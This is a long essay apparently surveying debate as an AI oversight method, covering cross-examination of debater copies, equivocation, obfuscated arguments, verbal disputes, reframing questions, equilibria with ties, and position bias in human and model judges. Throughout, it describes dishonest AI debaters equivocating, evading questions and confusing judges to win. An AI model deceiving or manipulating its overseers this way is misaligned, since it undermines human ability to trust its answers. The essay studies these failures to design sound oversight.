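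A debater can equivocate on a word even when each of its meanings is exact. In an example that Barnes and colleagues use to illustrate their rules, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the debater has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5. If it excludes 5, the only prime in the range is 7.

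### Cross-examination

Kovařík and Carey suggest rules that track each debater's commitments, so that a debater who contradicts an earlier argument loses. A record of sentences alone would not catch the iceberg argument, because the debater never withdraws the sentence "the displacement of the iceberg increases". Barnes told Filan that she first thought of making debaters write down every claim they might need before the debate began, but there would be far too many. The solution was to question a version of the debater that does not know how the debate continued. It came through Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory.

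The resulting rule, cross-examination, works as follows.

1. When a debater makes a statement, the system keeps a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later, the opponent chooses a statement and writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. It cannot communicate with any other copy, and it does not know which part of the argument the opponent means to attack.
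4. The opponent may ask the same question perhaps ten times, each time of a fresh copy, and choose which answer to show the judge.

A statement then means whatever the debater would have said it meant right after writing it. Copies are easy to make if the debaters are programs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) suggests either running several copies of a language model or removing the earlier messages of the debate from the model's input.

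In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. If the copies consistently answer "only the ice", the claim that displacement increases is true, and the honest debater attacks the step from that claim to the spilled water, because more ice below the waterline does not mean more displacement in total. If the copies consistently answer "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim itself, pointing out that the air escaped rather than sinking lower in the water.

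The copies may also refuse to choose, or answer that neither description is right. The honest debater can then rephrase the question to address the objection. If the copies still won't answer, the honest debater can show the exchange to the judge as evidence of evasion. A debater who has declined to say whether a claim is true should not be able to rely on that claim later.

Answering at random is a poor defence. Any two different answers show a contradiction, and if each copy chooses between two readings by tossing a coin, the chance that ten copies all agree is 1 in 512. But the opponent's freedom to choose which answer to show could also hurt an honest debater. If its copies give an odd answer 5% of the time through carelessness, ten questions will produce at least one odd answer about 40% of the time. The judge then has to decide whether the debater made a careless mistake or changed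 its meaning. A commenter on the post saw a similar weakness in a version for human players, where someone could ask a question so obscure that two honest teammates would answer it differently.

Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised approximations. In one, a player who is surprised by an answer rewinds the debate to the disputed statement, the opponent settles what it meant, and play resumes from there. This requires players to act in good faith, since a losing player could rewind forever. In another, which the team had not tried, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate stands in for the copy. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give no figures comparing judges' accuracy with and without it, so the experimental support is the impression of the people who designed the rule. The reasoning about the iceberg is easy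 to check without an experiment, though, and it seems sound as long as one question is enough to tell the readings apart.

### The rise from PSPACE to NEXP

There is also a theoretical argument for cross-examination. In the formal version of debate, optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE but nothing harder, because a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript can search every possible debate in turn.

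A debate might concern a computation that runs for 2ⁿ steps and whose memory at each step holds more than the judge could read. The dishonest debater gives a wrong final state and describes a state halfway through. If the states were short, the honest debater could see which half contained an error and challenge it. Because they are long, the dishonest debater can describe the middle state only loosely. After a couple of rounds, the states at both ends of the disputed stretch are only loosely described too. Some exact versions of the middle state fit the beginning and others fit the end, but none fits both. The iceberg argument has the same problem, but with two possible readings instead of exponentially many.

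Under cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the game for any single bit of any state of the computation. If the copies' answers are consistent, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to a complete record of the computation, although nobody could write it down. Because the final state is wrong, some step in the record must break the rules of the computation, and the judge can check that step because it involves only a few bits. If the copies are inconsistent, asking about the same bit several times will expose them. The record may also include a proposed solution to a problem, followed by the computation that checks it. This extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long.

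The argument assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because the honest one must find a single bad step among 2ⁿ. It also assumes that the honest debater knows what the opponent's copies will answer. The team's reason was that both debaters are copies of one model and could share its internal activations. A reader objected that two copies might spend their effort on different things, and the team conceded that it was fairly uncertain about the details.

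Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium. A dishonest debater benefits if its copies agree with one another but the opponent, which is another copy of the same model, can't predict what they will say. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which teammates lose unless they play the same move and have no way to agree on one in secret. A fixed move is easy to beat, and a random choice will often fail to match the teammate's. This could matter because the definition of resolving a question can't be applied to a game without an equilibrium.

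In 2021 Barnes told Filan that unlimited computing power was a totally unreasonable assumption and that obfuscated arguments made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped. She and Christiano had by then concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for problems in MA, which are roughly those whose answers come with an argument short enough to write out in full and check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still gives the larger class NEXP for debate with cross-examination, although it also explains the problem of obfuscated arguments.

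Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove a result for debaters with limited computing power. The debate is about a computation of *T* steps, where *T* is at most polynomial in the length of the question. Alice writes out the whole record, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge reads only that step. The honest debater does only slightly more work than the computation requires, and the judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however long the record is. The theorem covers only computations that people could have checked by reading the whole record, so cross-examination saves the judge time but does not extend debate to harder problems.

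### Tests with language models

Language models are easy to copy, so they suit tests of cross-examination, but most experiments have used simpler rules. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, copies of Claude 2 argued about passages that the judge, another model, could not read. Training raised the judge's accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%, compared with 67.0% for a similarly trained judge that saw no arguments. But the debaters never saw each other's arguments, because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents. The debaters therefore did not attack particular claims and had no reason to reinterpret their own.

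*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave each debater two speeches and let it read the opponent's first speech before writing its second. A debater could reinterpret a claim in its second speech, and nobody could question a copy of the debater from before the change. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic decides whether it agrees with the proposed answer before any speeches begin. This fixes the critic's side, but the critic can still change what it means by its words.

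*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that on code and logic problems, most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message, and that removing the later rebuttals left the judge's scores essentially unchanged. Equivocation helps a debater mainly when answering an attack. If those answers hardly affect the verdict, there was probably little equivocation in the experiment for cross-examination to prevent. A good test would need longer arguments and debaters trained well enough to exploit an ambiguous phrase.

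The nearest thing to such a test is probably *LM vs LM* (2023), in which one language model questions another about a factual claim and looks for inconsistencies in the answers. This substantially improved the detection of factual errors, which supports the idea that models often contradict themselves when questioned about a false claim. However, there was no rival debater or separate judge, and a model with a consistent false belief could pass the questioning.

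### What the asker meant

Even if cross-examination works perfectly, it establishes only what a debater meant. This is enough in the flea example. If Bob's copies answer that "dog" means anything that looks and barks like one, Alice can point out that looking like a dog does not make permethrin safe. But if the question is whether the animal is a cat or a dog, Alice's copies can all give one definition and Bob's copies another, and the judge still has to choose between the definitions. The judge's instructions make this harder, because they state that exactly one player is trying to make true claims.

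The OpenAI team's choice of puzzles shows how much its work depended on questions having a settled meaning. Barnes and colleagues wanted puzzles that debaters could answer by understanding the problem. They ruled out one about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, because videos showed what a slinky does but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation of why. They also wanted each puzzle to have one clearly right answer for anyone who understood it. While constructing dishonest arguments, the team realised that several promising puzzles were underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer.

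The team hoped to repair such puzzles by rewording them, which was sensible because the experiment had to compare verdicts with a known answer. But any support the debates give to cross-examination therefore comes from questions whose meaning the experimenters had tried to settle beforehand. The ambiguity arose even in short physics puzzles, and careful people noticed it only when they tried to argue for the wrong answer. Questions about policy or ethics are unlikely to be better specified.

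In later experiments the team let the debaters consult a "question-definer", who could explain what a puzzle's wording meant but did not see the debate or know the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also bring in a meaning from outside the debate, using human raters to give a vague term a fairly exact meaning. In their example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning that leaves out any study with clear methodological flaws. If Alice excludes a study, she estimates how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in it, say three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters read the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her estimate.

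A member of the OpenAI team, replying to comments on *Writeup*, considered treating the asker like a debater, so that a question would mean whatever a snapshot of the asker, taken when they wrote it, would say it meant. The team member was fairly comfortable with this for questions that debaters write during a debate, but was less sure about the question that starts the debate and did not know whether its meaning should include things the asker has yet to learn. Someone who writes a physics puzzle can probably say whether to ignore friction, but someone who asks whether Armstrong's animal is a cat may never have considered whether genes or looks should decide it. Ten copies of that person might well give different answers, as a dishonest debater's copies would, even though none of them would be evading the question.

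## Reframing the question

Someone who cannot say what they meant by "cat" can still ask a different question. Kovařík and Carey's formal model of debate allows this because it lets the designer choose the question and the permitted answers, though it treats τ, the distance between an answer and the truth, as fixed. If "Is this animal a cat?" has no τ, the designer cannot give it one, but may be able to replace it with a similar question that has one. However, several similar questions are available, and they have different answers.

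### Barring the disputed word

Before replacing a question, it helps to check whether the dispute is only about a word. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Taboo Your Words*, suggests forbidding the word to find out. Suppose Albert thinks that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry thinks it does not. Without the word "sound", Albert claims that the fall causes acoustic vibrations and Barry claims that it causes no auditory experience, so both can be right. But if Albert expects Socrates to die after drinking hemlock and Barry expects him to live, they still disagree no matter which words are forbidden.

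The test can also expose false agreement. *Taboo Your Words* includes a guess that at least half of a group of futurists would predict artificial intelligence within thirty years, but would turn out to expect quite different things if they had to describe it without the term. This matters for debate, where both debaters may learn to say "cat" only because the judge accepts it easily.

In *Verbal disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2011) works out the test in more detail. One of his examples comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, so that they always face each other with the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He passes to its north, east, south and west, but he is never behind it. Everyone agrees about the movements, so only the meaning of "go round" is in dispute. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises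 wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. Whether a dispute is verbal therefore depends on the parties as well as the sentence. If two people argued over the same sentence because they disagreed about whether the animal was a squirrel or a mouse, their dispute would be factual.

His test, the method of elimination, applies to a dispute over a sentence *S* that may be verbal with respect to a term *T*.

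1. Bar the use of *T*. It saves time to bar its undisputed synonyms too.
2. Look for a sentence *S′* in the remaining vocabulary such that the parties disagree about *S′*, their disagreement about it is not verbal, and it is part of the dispute over *S*.
3. Finding such a sentence shows that the parties disagree about more than a word, either in the original dispute or in one close to it. Finding none shows that the original dispute is wholly verbal, unless they have run out of vocabulary.

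Roughly, the dispute over *S′* is "part of" the dispute over *S* if reasonable parties who came to agree that *S′* was true would also agree that *S* was true, and if they would likewise agree that *S* was false on agreeing that *S′* was false. For example, people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer may also disagree about whether he attacked the victim with a knife. If the parties can't tell whether the dispute over *S′* is itself verbal, they can repeat the test on the words in *S′*.

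Armstrong's animal has a cat's genes but looks and behaves like a dog. Under Chalmers's test, Alice and Bob can't use the words "cat", "dog", "feline" or "canine", and without them they have no fact left to dispute. They might still disagree about the sentence "names for animals should follow ancestry", and settling that would settle the original question. But Chalmers excludes such sentences, because resolving them settles the original question only by settling what a word means. Alice and Bob's dispute is therefore wholly verbal by his test.

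The dispute stays verbal even if epistemicists are right that "cat" has a sharp boundary nobody can find. Chalmers discusses the same possibility for "tall". If two speakers disagree about whether someone is tall, one of them would be right, but once they agree on the person's height, nothing important depends on knowing which. He allows that the answer could matter if someone had offered a prize that depended on whether the word applied. Debate training always rewards the winner, so the debaters have a similar reason to argue over a label that nobody else needs.

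### When there are no simpler words

The exception in the last step covers what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, "good", speakers who barred it could no longer state a moral disagreement, but they might still have one. He thinks something similar happens in English. If a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about which acts are right, they can bar "right" and restate the dispute using "ought". If they bar every moral word, they may agree about everything they can still say but still disagree about what is right. He calls this a bedrock dispute, a real disagreement about a concept so basic that no simpler terms can clarify it. Disputes about whether mice are conscious may be another case.

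So if the parties find no *S′*, either the dispute is verbal or it has reached bedrock, and Chalmers accepts that they have to decide which in some other way. A losing debater could exploit this by insisting that "cat" is bedrock. The judge should not believe this, because two people who agree on everything about an object except whether it is a car are surely disagreeing about a word, and "cat" seems no different. The same claim about "ought" is much harder to dismiss. Chalmers also has no conclusive argument against philosophers who think that concepts form a web with no basic layer. If they are right, the test has no privileged stopping point. Cohnitz notes that some philosophers also deny that drawing distinctions is enough to detect or resolve verbal disputes.

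The test also assumes that the participants want to find out what they disagree about. Debaters are rewarded for winning, so a designer would have to enforce the ban. A program can reject any statement that contains "cat", but the judge has to notice a paraphrase such as "a member of the species that purrs". Kovařík and Carey describe the same division of labour for a rule against repetition, where a program can block a repeated string but only a judge can recognise a rephrased point.

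For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with two numbered ones. Cat₁ could mean an animal with a cat's genes, and cat₂ an animal with a cat's looks and behaviour. Alice and Bob would then agree that their animal is a cat₁ but not a cat₂. Yudkowsky warns against substituting a new word and recommends describing what one would observe and how the thing works. Numbered words save space in a debate with 250 characters a turn, but a judge who reads "cat₁" may still think "cat". Yudkowsky's advice is probably safer whenever there is room for a description.

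### Five ways to reword the question

After removing the word, the asker still needs a question. Chalmers recommends asking what role we want X to play, and then finding out what can play it. Scientists already do this with some disputed categories. A commenter on the post by Barnes and colleagues gives the example "Are viruses alive?" and says that people dealt with it by understanding the complications and no longer needing a yes or no. Biologists can still debate whether a given virus can copy itself outside a cell. The question about the animal can be reworded in at least five ways, and some work much better than others.

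**Does it carry cat DNA?** A laboratory could settle this debate by sequencing a cheek swab and comparing the result with a reference genome. The judge would have to trust the laboratory, since the photograph can't show the animal's DNA. Bob's whole case rests on looks and behaviour, which don't count under this wording. The new question also has borderline cases, though Armstrong's animal isn't one of them. Bengal cats, for example, descend partly from a wild species, the leopard cat, and for a recent hybrid the asker would have to say how much DNA of each kind is enough.

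**Would most people shown the photo say "dog"?** A survey would settle this. With 1,000 people chosen at random, the result would usually be within about three percentage points of the true share, so only a nearly even split would leave room for doubt. But the question is now about what people would say, not whether they would be right. They have not seen the genetic evidence, and many might change their minds if they had. The debaters would also need to know whether people may answer "I'm not sure", since allowing that answer could turn a majority for "dog" into a minority.

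**Which vaccine should a vet give it?** Vets routinely vaccinate cats against feline panleukopenia and dogs against canine distemper. The debaters could argue about which viruses can infect the animal's cells, and blood tests could show whether it produces antibodies after an injection. Its inherited biology probably matters more than its muzzle, so Alice is likely to win. The answer is useful to the vet but not to a neighbour worried about noise. Choosing a vaccine also requires a judgement about how much risk of side effects is acceptable, although a vet and an owner will rarely disagree enough to change the choice.

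**To what degree is it a cat?** Kovařík and Carey include "To what degree is *Y* true?" among the questions their model can handle. Each debater gives a number from 0 to 1. A debater's payoff is the distance between the opponent's number and the judge's final estimate, minus the distance between its own number and that estimate. Suppose Alice says 0.9, Bob says 0.2 and the judge ends at 0.6. Alice gets 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and Bob gets −0.1. If Bob had said 0.5 and the judge's estimate had stayed the same, Bob would have got 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Exaggerating can therefore lower a debater's payoff, which makes this format better than a choice between two labels.

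But it is hard to say what evidence would end this debate. Suppose the animal scores 1 for genes, 0 for looks and 0 for behaviour, and its degree of being a cat is a weighted average of the three. The degree then equals the weight given to genes, so Alice and Bob would still have the same dispute, only now about a number instead of a yes or no. Kovařík and Carey point out that a question whose answer has several dimensions can be split into several debates, each about one number. Alice and Bob would agree at once on 1, 0 and 0, but the asker would then have to combine the numbers.

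Methods for scoring probabilities do not help either. The OpenAI team that ran the physics debates noticed that rewarding debaters only for winning distorts the probabilities they give. If the honest figure for a claim is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% will look better whenever the claim proves true, which is 98% of the time. The team's remedy was a proper scoring rule, under which a debater maximises its expected score by giving its honest probability. Such a rule needs an outcome to compare with the forecast, and no future event will show whether 0.6 was the right degree for the animal.

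**Which description would mislead the asker least?** Researchers could test this by giving each description to people in the asker's position and asking them to predict, for example, whether the animal will bark at night and whether permethrin will harm it. People told "cat" will be wrong about the barking, and those told "dog" about the permethrin. "A cat by its genes, with the looks and habits of a dog" should cause few mistakes of either kind. The answer no longer depends only on the animal, because someone has to decide which mistakes count. For a landlord who cares only about noise, "dog" is good enough.

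### Judging by "better" instead of "true"

A designer can also keep the question and change what the judge decides about the answers. In the 2019 rules, Barnes and colleagues had the judge decide whether a claim together with an objection was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. The team later had debaters argue in every round over which answer to a question was better, because it is often unclear what would make a statement true. One of its examples was "The King of France is bald". France has no king, and philosophers disagree about whether this makes the sentence false or neither true nor false. Judging whether the sentence is true means taking a side in that dispute, which a judge can avoid by comparing the answers "he is bald" and "France has no king" instead.

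The basic argument for debate also requires the judge only to compare answers, not to call any of them true. Irving and colleagues observe that if a judge can rank any two holiday destinations, perfect play in a two-round debate finds the best one. Alice has to start with the best destination to win, because Bob can beat any other choice by naming a better one. The two answers don't have to contradict each other either. When a commenter passed on Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that debaters might argue for any two propositions, a member of Barnes and colleagues' team replied that the answers could be arbitrary.

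Another advantage is in handling statements that are true but misleading. Suppose that in a debate about the flea product, Bob says that the animal has a muzzle, barks, and comes when its owner whistles. Each claim is true, but together they suggest that a product for dogs will be safe. If Alice has to attack a single claim, she won't find a false one. The team therefore added a question to each round, asking which answer is better given everything said in that round. Alice can continue the debate on that question and argue that none of Bob's claims is relevant to the animal's body chemistry.

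The drawback is that "better" means nothing until someone supplies a standard, even for questions of fact. Suppose the question is whether morel mushrooms are safe to eat. Raw or undercooked morels can make people ill, and well-cooked ones rarely do. Alice answers "yes, if you cook them thoroughly" and Bob answers "no". Alice's answer is more accurate, but a judge who pictures a careless beginner may think Bob's is more helpful, and "more accurate and helpful" doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. The factual question has become partly a value question, so two judges who agree on every fact about morels could give opposite verdicts, and the debaters would have to learn how cautious their judge is.

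The earlier instruction to reward "the most useful true thing" avoids some of this because the judge discards untrue answers before ranking the rest by usefulness. Bob's answer about morels is therefore discarded before its usefulness is considered. With the animal, the judge may not know what to discard. A supervaluationist would discard both "cat" and "dog" and keep the fuller description, while an epistemicist could not tell which label to discard. It seems sensible to filter answers by truth wherever people agree on how to apply it, and only then ask which is "better". The judge would still decide the animal's case by their own standards, but could not use those standards to override the facts about mushrooms.

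### Who chooses the frame

The main objection to reframing is that whoever chooses the new question may be choosing the answer. Alice wins if the debate is about DNA, and Bob wins if it is about what people say when they see the photo. Both verdicts would be correct, and every claim in both debates could be true, so a dishonest designer would only need to deceive the judge about which question was worth asking.

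Holding a debate about the frame does not obviously help. Alice and Bob first argue about whether the animal is a cat or a dog, then about whether genes or looks should decide it, then about whether the animal's health matters more than the neighbours' sleep. Each answer depends on a standard that a debater can challenge. Barnes and colleagues limit the number of rounds, which guarantees that the argument stops, but the judge may then have to rule on a question about frames that the debaters have not fully argued.

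The regress ends better if it reaches a fact, such as the asker's purpose. Whether genes or looks should decide may depend on whether the asker is treating fleas or reading a lease, and the asker may have said which in the first message. If the asker has no purpose in mind, the debaters are left arguing about how people ought to use the word. Chalmers interprets the astronomers' dispute over whether Pluto is a planet this way, and borrows C. S. Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for it. He considers such questions substantive, but thinks the answers may depend on our purposes and values.

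Who chooses the frame, and when, therefore matters a great deal. Kovařík and Carey note that the designer, the judge and the person who selects the question may be different people, but they do not model the consequences.

The asker could set the frame before the debate starts. If the owner writes "I want to vaccinate it" in advance, neither debater can influence the frame. A member of Barnes and colleagues' team wondered whether there is only one question, "what should I do?", which the asker has to clarify. But an asker who chooses in advance does so before learning what is odd about the animal. An owner with fleas to treat might write that "dog" means anything that looks and barks like one, not knowing that an animal can do both without having a dog's body chemistry. The debate would correctly return "dog", and the owner would poison the animal. Askers can also have an interest in the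 answer. A tenant whose lease bans dogs could ask whether the animal carries cat DNA and show the landlord the truthful answer, "yes", as evidence that the animal is allowed.

If the judge chooses the frame, the choice can wait until the debaters have brought up the permethrin, and in the flea case waiting would save the animal. But the debaters then have a strong reason to influence the choice, so Armstrong's worry about manipulation returns. Alice will dwell on the genes and Bob on the muzzle, much as they did when they were arguing about the label. Judges will also differ, and if 60% of them lean towards genes, both debaters will learn to say "cat" even though nobody has decided that genes are what matters to this asker.

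The debaters may know more than anyone else about what depends on the choice of frame, but Alice will propose the DNA question and Bob the photo question. Barnes and colleagues worried about players gaining control of the framework in the physics debates, so they had both players present their arguments at the same time before attacking each other's. This stops a debater from setting the frame by speaking first, but the judge still has to choose between two frames. A designer could instead have the debaters agree on a frame before assigning them answers to defend. Neither would then gain by favouring genes or looks, but they would need a separate reward for picking a useful frame.

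A fixed rule such as "Classify animals by ancestry" gives the same answer whoever asks and however well Bob argues, and critics can read it before anyone applies it. Under this rule the animal is a cat, which helps the vet but not the neighbour. Whoever writes such a rule decides the outcome of many debates at once, usually without having thought of the strange cases. Sometimes, however, the asker needs an outside rule. Chalmers points out that the meaning of a word can have serious consequences in laws, contracts and promises. If the lease bans dogs, the tenant needs to know what "dog" means in the lease, and an answer about vaccines wouldn't help.

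For this animal, the debaters should probably describe what follows from each frame and let the asker choose afterwards. Claims about permethrin or barking are factual, so each debater can catch the other's errors. Their rivalry also helps bring out the frames, since Alice gains by mentioning any purpose for which "cat" is the better answer, and Bob by mentioning any for which "dog" is. But neither gains by raising a matter on which both answers lead to the same advice. For example, vets vaccinate both cats and dogs against rabies, so an owner who needed to hear about rabies might not hear about it from either debater.

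## Several equally good answers and what ties do to the game

A fact about a passport decided the vacation debate between Alaska and Bali, but Armstrong doubts that most holiday decisions depend on a fact like that. He objects that the question has "too many right answers", meaning answers the asker would endorse at the end of a debate. Without saying anything false, Alice can describe untamed wilderness until the asker feels that they have always been an explorer, and Bob can describe an ancient civilisation until the same person feels that they have always been a student of history. In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, Kovařík (2020) writes that he would not trust himself to judge questions about the best place for his own vacation or the future of the universe.

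Armstrong's description fits two situations. Alaska and Bali may be equally good by a standard the asker already has, or the asker may have no stable standard and adopt whichever one a debater suggests. (The two places could also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal.) The debaters' rewards depend only on how often each answer wins, and each can win half the time in either situation.

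### Four small games

Kovařík and Carey simplify the analysis by separating the choice of answers from the argument that follows. Once Alice has said "Alaska" and Bob has said "Bali", the argument is a zero-sum game in which each sees every move the other makes. Any such game has a single value under best play, so one number can represent the whole argument. Let *v*(*a*, *b*) be the chance that a debater defending *a* beats one defending *b*, minus the chance of the reverse, when both argue as well as they can and speak in random order. It lies between −1 and 1, *v*(*b*, *a*) is −*v*(*a*, *b*), and *v*(*a*, *a*) is 0.

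A debater can also choose its answer at random, with a fixed probability for each. Because the rules treat the debaters alike, neither can expect an average payoff above zero at equilibrium. A mix of answers is therefore an equilibrium strategy exactly when it does not lose, on average, to any single answer. The next four examples use made-up win rates to show what this condition implies.

Suppose first that Alaska and Bali tie, so *v* is 0, and that each beats a third destination, a motorway hotel, by 0.8, which means winning 90% of the time. A debater who names the hotel one time in ten loses 0.08 on average to an opponent who always names Alaska. A debater who never names the hotel doesn't lose to anyone on average. Every mix of Alaska and Bali is therefore an equilibrium strategy, including always naming Alaska or always naming Bali, so the debate rules out the hotel but doesn't determine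 which of the other two to choose.

Something other than the debate then has to determine which one the model gives, and it may be an accident of earlier training. Say the model starts out naming the hotel 60% of the time, Alaska 30% and Bali 10%. Alaska and Bali earn the same average reward against any opponent, so if training makes an answer more common according to the reward it earns, the two grow at the same rate. The model ends up naming Alaska 75% of the time and Bali 25%, which is the same three-to-one ratio it had at the start. In practice, random noise would probably disturb this ratio, and nothing would restore it.

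Now suppose that Alaska wins 52% of its debates against Bali, so *v* is 0.04. Alaska becomes the only equilibrium answer, because a debater who ever says Bali will, on average, lose slightly more often than they win against one who always says Alaska. It would take about 2,400 debates to distinguish a 52% win rate from chance, but training that runs long enough can pick up the difference. Alaska may have this edge only because it is slightly easier to describe well, and not because of anything about the holidays themselves.

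The harm this does depends on what the 52% represents. If each judge is almost evenly torn, sending everyone to Alaska does them very little harm. If instead 52% of judges firmly prefer Alaska, 48% firmly prefer Bali, and the debaters can't tell which kind of judge they have, the payoff is the same but nearly half the judges get the wrong holiday. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove a general result of this kind for a training method in which two language models compete to write the response people prefer, without debating it. If no two responses tie and a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the models give only that response at equilibrium.

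The third example is a cycle. Alaska beats Bali, Bali beats Crete and Crete beats Alaska, all by the same margin. Any single answer loses to another, so a debater has to vary the answer, and the only safe mix gives each one a third of the time. If Alaska instead beats Bali by 0.6 while the other two margins are 0.2, the equilibrium gives Crete 60% and the others 20% each. Each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so changing Alaska's margin over Bali changes how often the debaters recommend Crete.

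Circles can arise even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks the places Alaska, Bali, Crete; a second ranks them Bali, Crete, Alaska; and a third ranks them Crete, Alaska, Bali. Two of the three then prefer Alaska to Bali, two prefer Bali to Crete, and two prefer Crete to Alaska. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this pattern, known as the Condorcet paradox, to compare training methods. Choosing at random with the equilibrium chances is an established voting rule called a maximal lottery, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid breaking such circles arbitrarily.

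When there are many possible answers, a clear majority favourite may be rare. Liu and colleagues show that if three people rank *n* responses at random, the chance that one response beats every other by majority shrinks roughly as 1/√*n*, so a hundred times as many responses make a favourite about ten times less likely. Real people don't rank holidays at random, and shared tastes, such as a dislike of motorway hotels, make their rankings somewhat more alike. Training also might not settle on the right mix. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why two copies of a system trained against each other should reliably converge on optimal play, and in a game like rock-paper-scissors simple learners often keep cycling through strategies.

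The true answer to the earlier question of whether permethrin is safe for Armstrong's genetic cat is "no", and in an ordinary debate "no" beats "yes" by 0.9. If the judge can declare a tie, and whoever defends "yes" can always confuse matters enough to get one, then *v* is 0 and "yes" becomes an equilibrium answer. Both debaters could give it in every debate, and neither would gain by switching to "no".

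Forbidding ties would not fix this if a confused judge then guessed, because an even guess also makes *v* equal to 0. Making the confusion less reliable does help. If it fails one time in twenty and the true answer wins those debates, *v* is 0.05 and "no" is again the only equilibrium answer. But the debaters then learn from only one debate in twenty, and they may get better at confusing the judge faster than they learn to be honest.

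### Judges who follow the first speaker

A biased judge can also produce an even record. Suppose that 80% of the time the judge sides with whoever speaks first, whatever the answers are. Alaska wins 80% of the debates in which Alice opens and 20% of those in which Bob does. With the order chosen at random, each place wins half the time and *v* is 0, just as if the asker liked them equally.

Running each debate in both orders helps distinguish a judge who favors the first speaker from one who tosses a coin. The first judge gives both verdicts to whichever side speaks first in 64% of pairs, and to whichever side speaks last in only 4%. For the coin-tossing judge, each figure is 25%. It takes several pairs to tell them apart, because the coin-tossing judge also changes the verdict in half of the pairs.

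*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges picked the true side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where the researchers had not tried to trigger a bias, the figures were 75% and 32%, though that sample contained only 72 cases. The researchers balanced the speaking order, so the main figures average about 52%. Someone who saw only that average would think the judges could barely distinguish the sides and would miss the 22-point effect of speaking order. These questions had true answers, so the near-tie came from the judging.

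Language models used as judges have similar trouble. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve model judges and found that, on average, they kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the order of the responses was swapped. They chose whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. In legal disputes, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reversing the order of the parties changed the result in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. Three of the models leaned towards the first party and five towards the second.

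A model's overall average can hide much of this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two model judges on 29 questions. One judge preferred the first response on 17 of them, which is not significantly different from chance. Yet position significantly affected both judges on 24 of the 29 questions. So a designer who wants to know whether Alaska and Bali tie has to test that pair in both orders rather than rely on a general finding that the judge is fair.

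A common rule for model judges includes this check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends judging each pair in both orders, accepting a consistent verdict and recording an inconsistent one as a tie. This does not change what the debaters should aim for. If Alice wins with chance *p* when she speaks first and *q* when she speaks second, a single debate in random order gives her an average payoff of *p* + *q* − 1. Judging both orders gives her the same average if two wins score 1, a split scores 0 and two losses score −1. The rule is useful because it records how often the order decided the result.

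Irving and colleagues suggest other remedies. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, although this game may be harder to learn. The judge could read two debates, one in each order, and decide who did better overall, which doubles the reading. The side with the worse position could also get a fixed bonus, like the 6.5 extra points that the second player receives in Go. All three remedies address one debater's unfair advantage over the other, but none shows whether Alaska and Bali are equally good. A change of verdict doesn't show that either, because judges are probably easiest to sway when the options are close.

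### How published rules treat ties

If Alice and Bob both say "Alaska" under the original rules, the judge still has to pick as winner whoever says the more useful true thing about it. Both debaters therefore still have a reason to argue well, or at least to argue over details. Kovařík and Carey's model uses a coin toss for ties, and so does Kovařík's later proposal, which rewards whichever of two answers the judge prefers, "flipping a coin if indifferent". He thinks comparing answers is easier than scoring them, since most people can say that they prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla but not how good vanilla is out of ten.

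Some experiments avoid ties by assigning each debater an answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), one debater always argued for the correct answer and the other for an incorrect one. This works for testing whether judges find the truth, but not for the vacation question, because nobody can say in advance which answer is incorrect.

Irving and colleagues also consider a graded score, in which the judge gives Alice any number *a* from −1 to 1 and Bob gets −*a*, so a perfect tie is 0. They propose it because, when only wins count, a debater who is slightly behind gains by making the result more uncertain, much as a losing Go player starts a large fight. Suppose Alice is certain to score −0.2 unless she makes a reckless argument, which would give her a 40% chance of +0.4 and a 60% chance of −0.9. If only winning matters, the argument raises her chance of winning from zero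 to 40%. Under graded scores, it lowers her average score from −0.2 to −0.38, so she should not make it.

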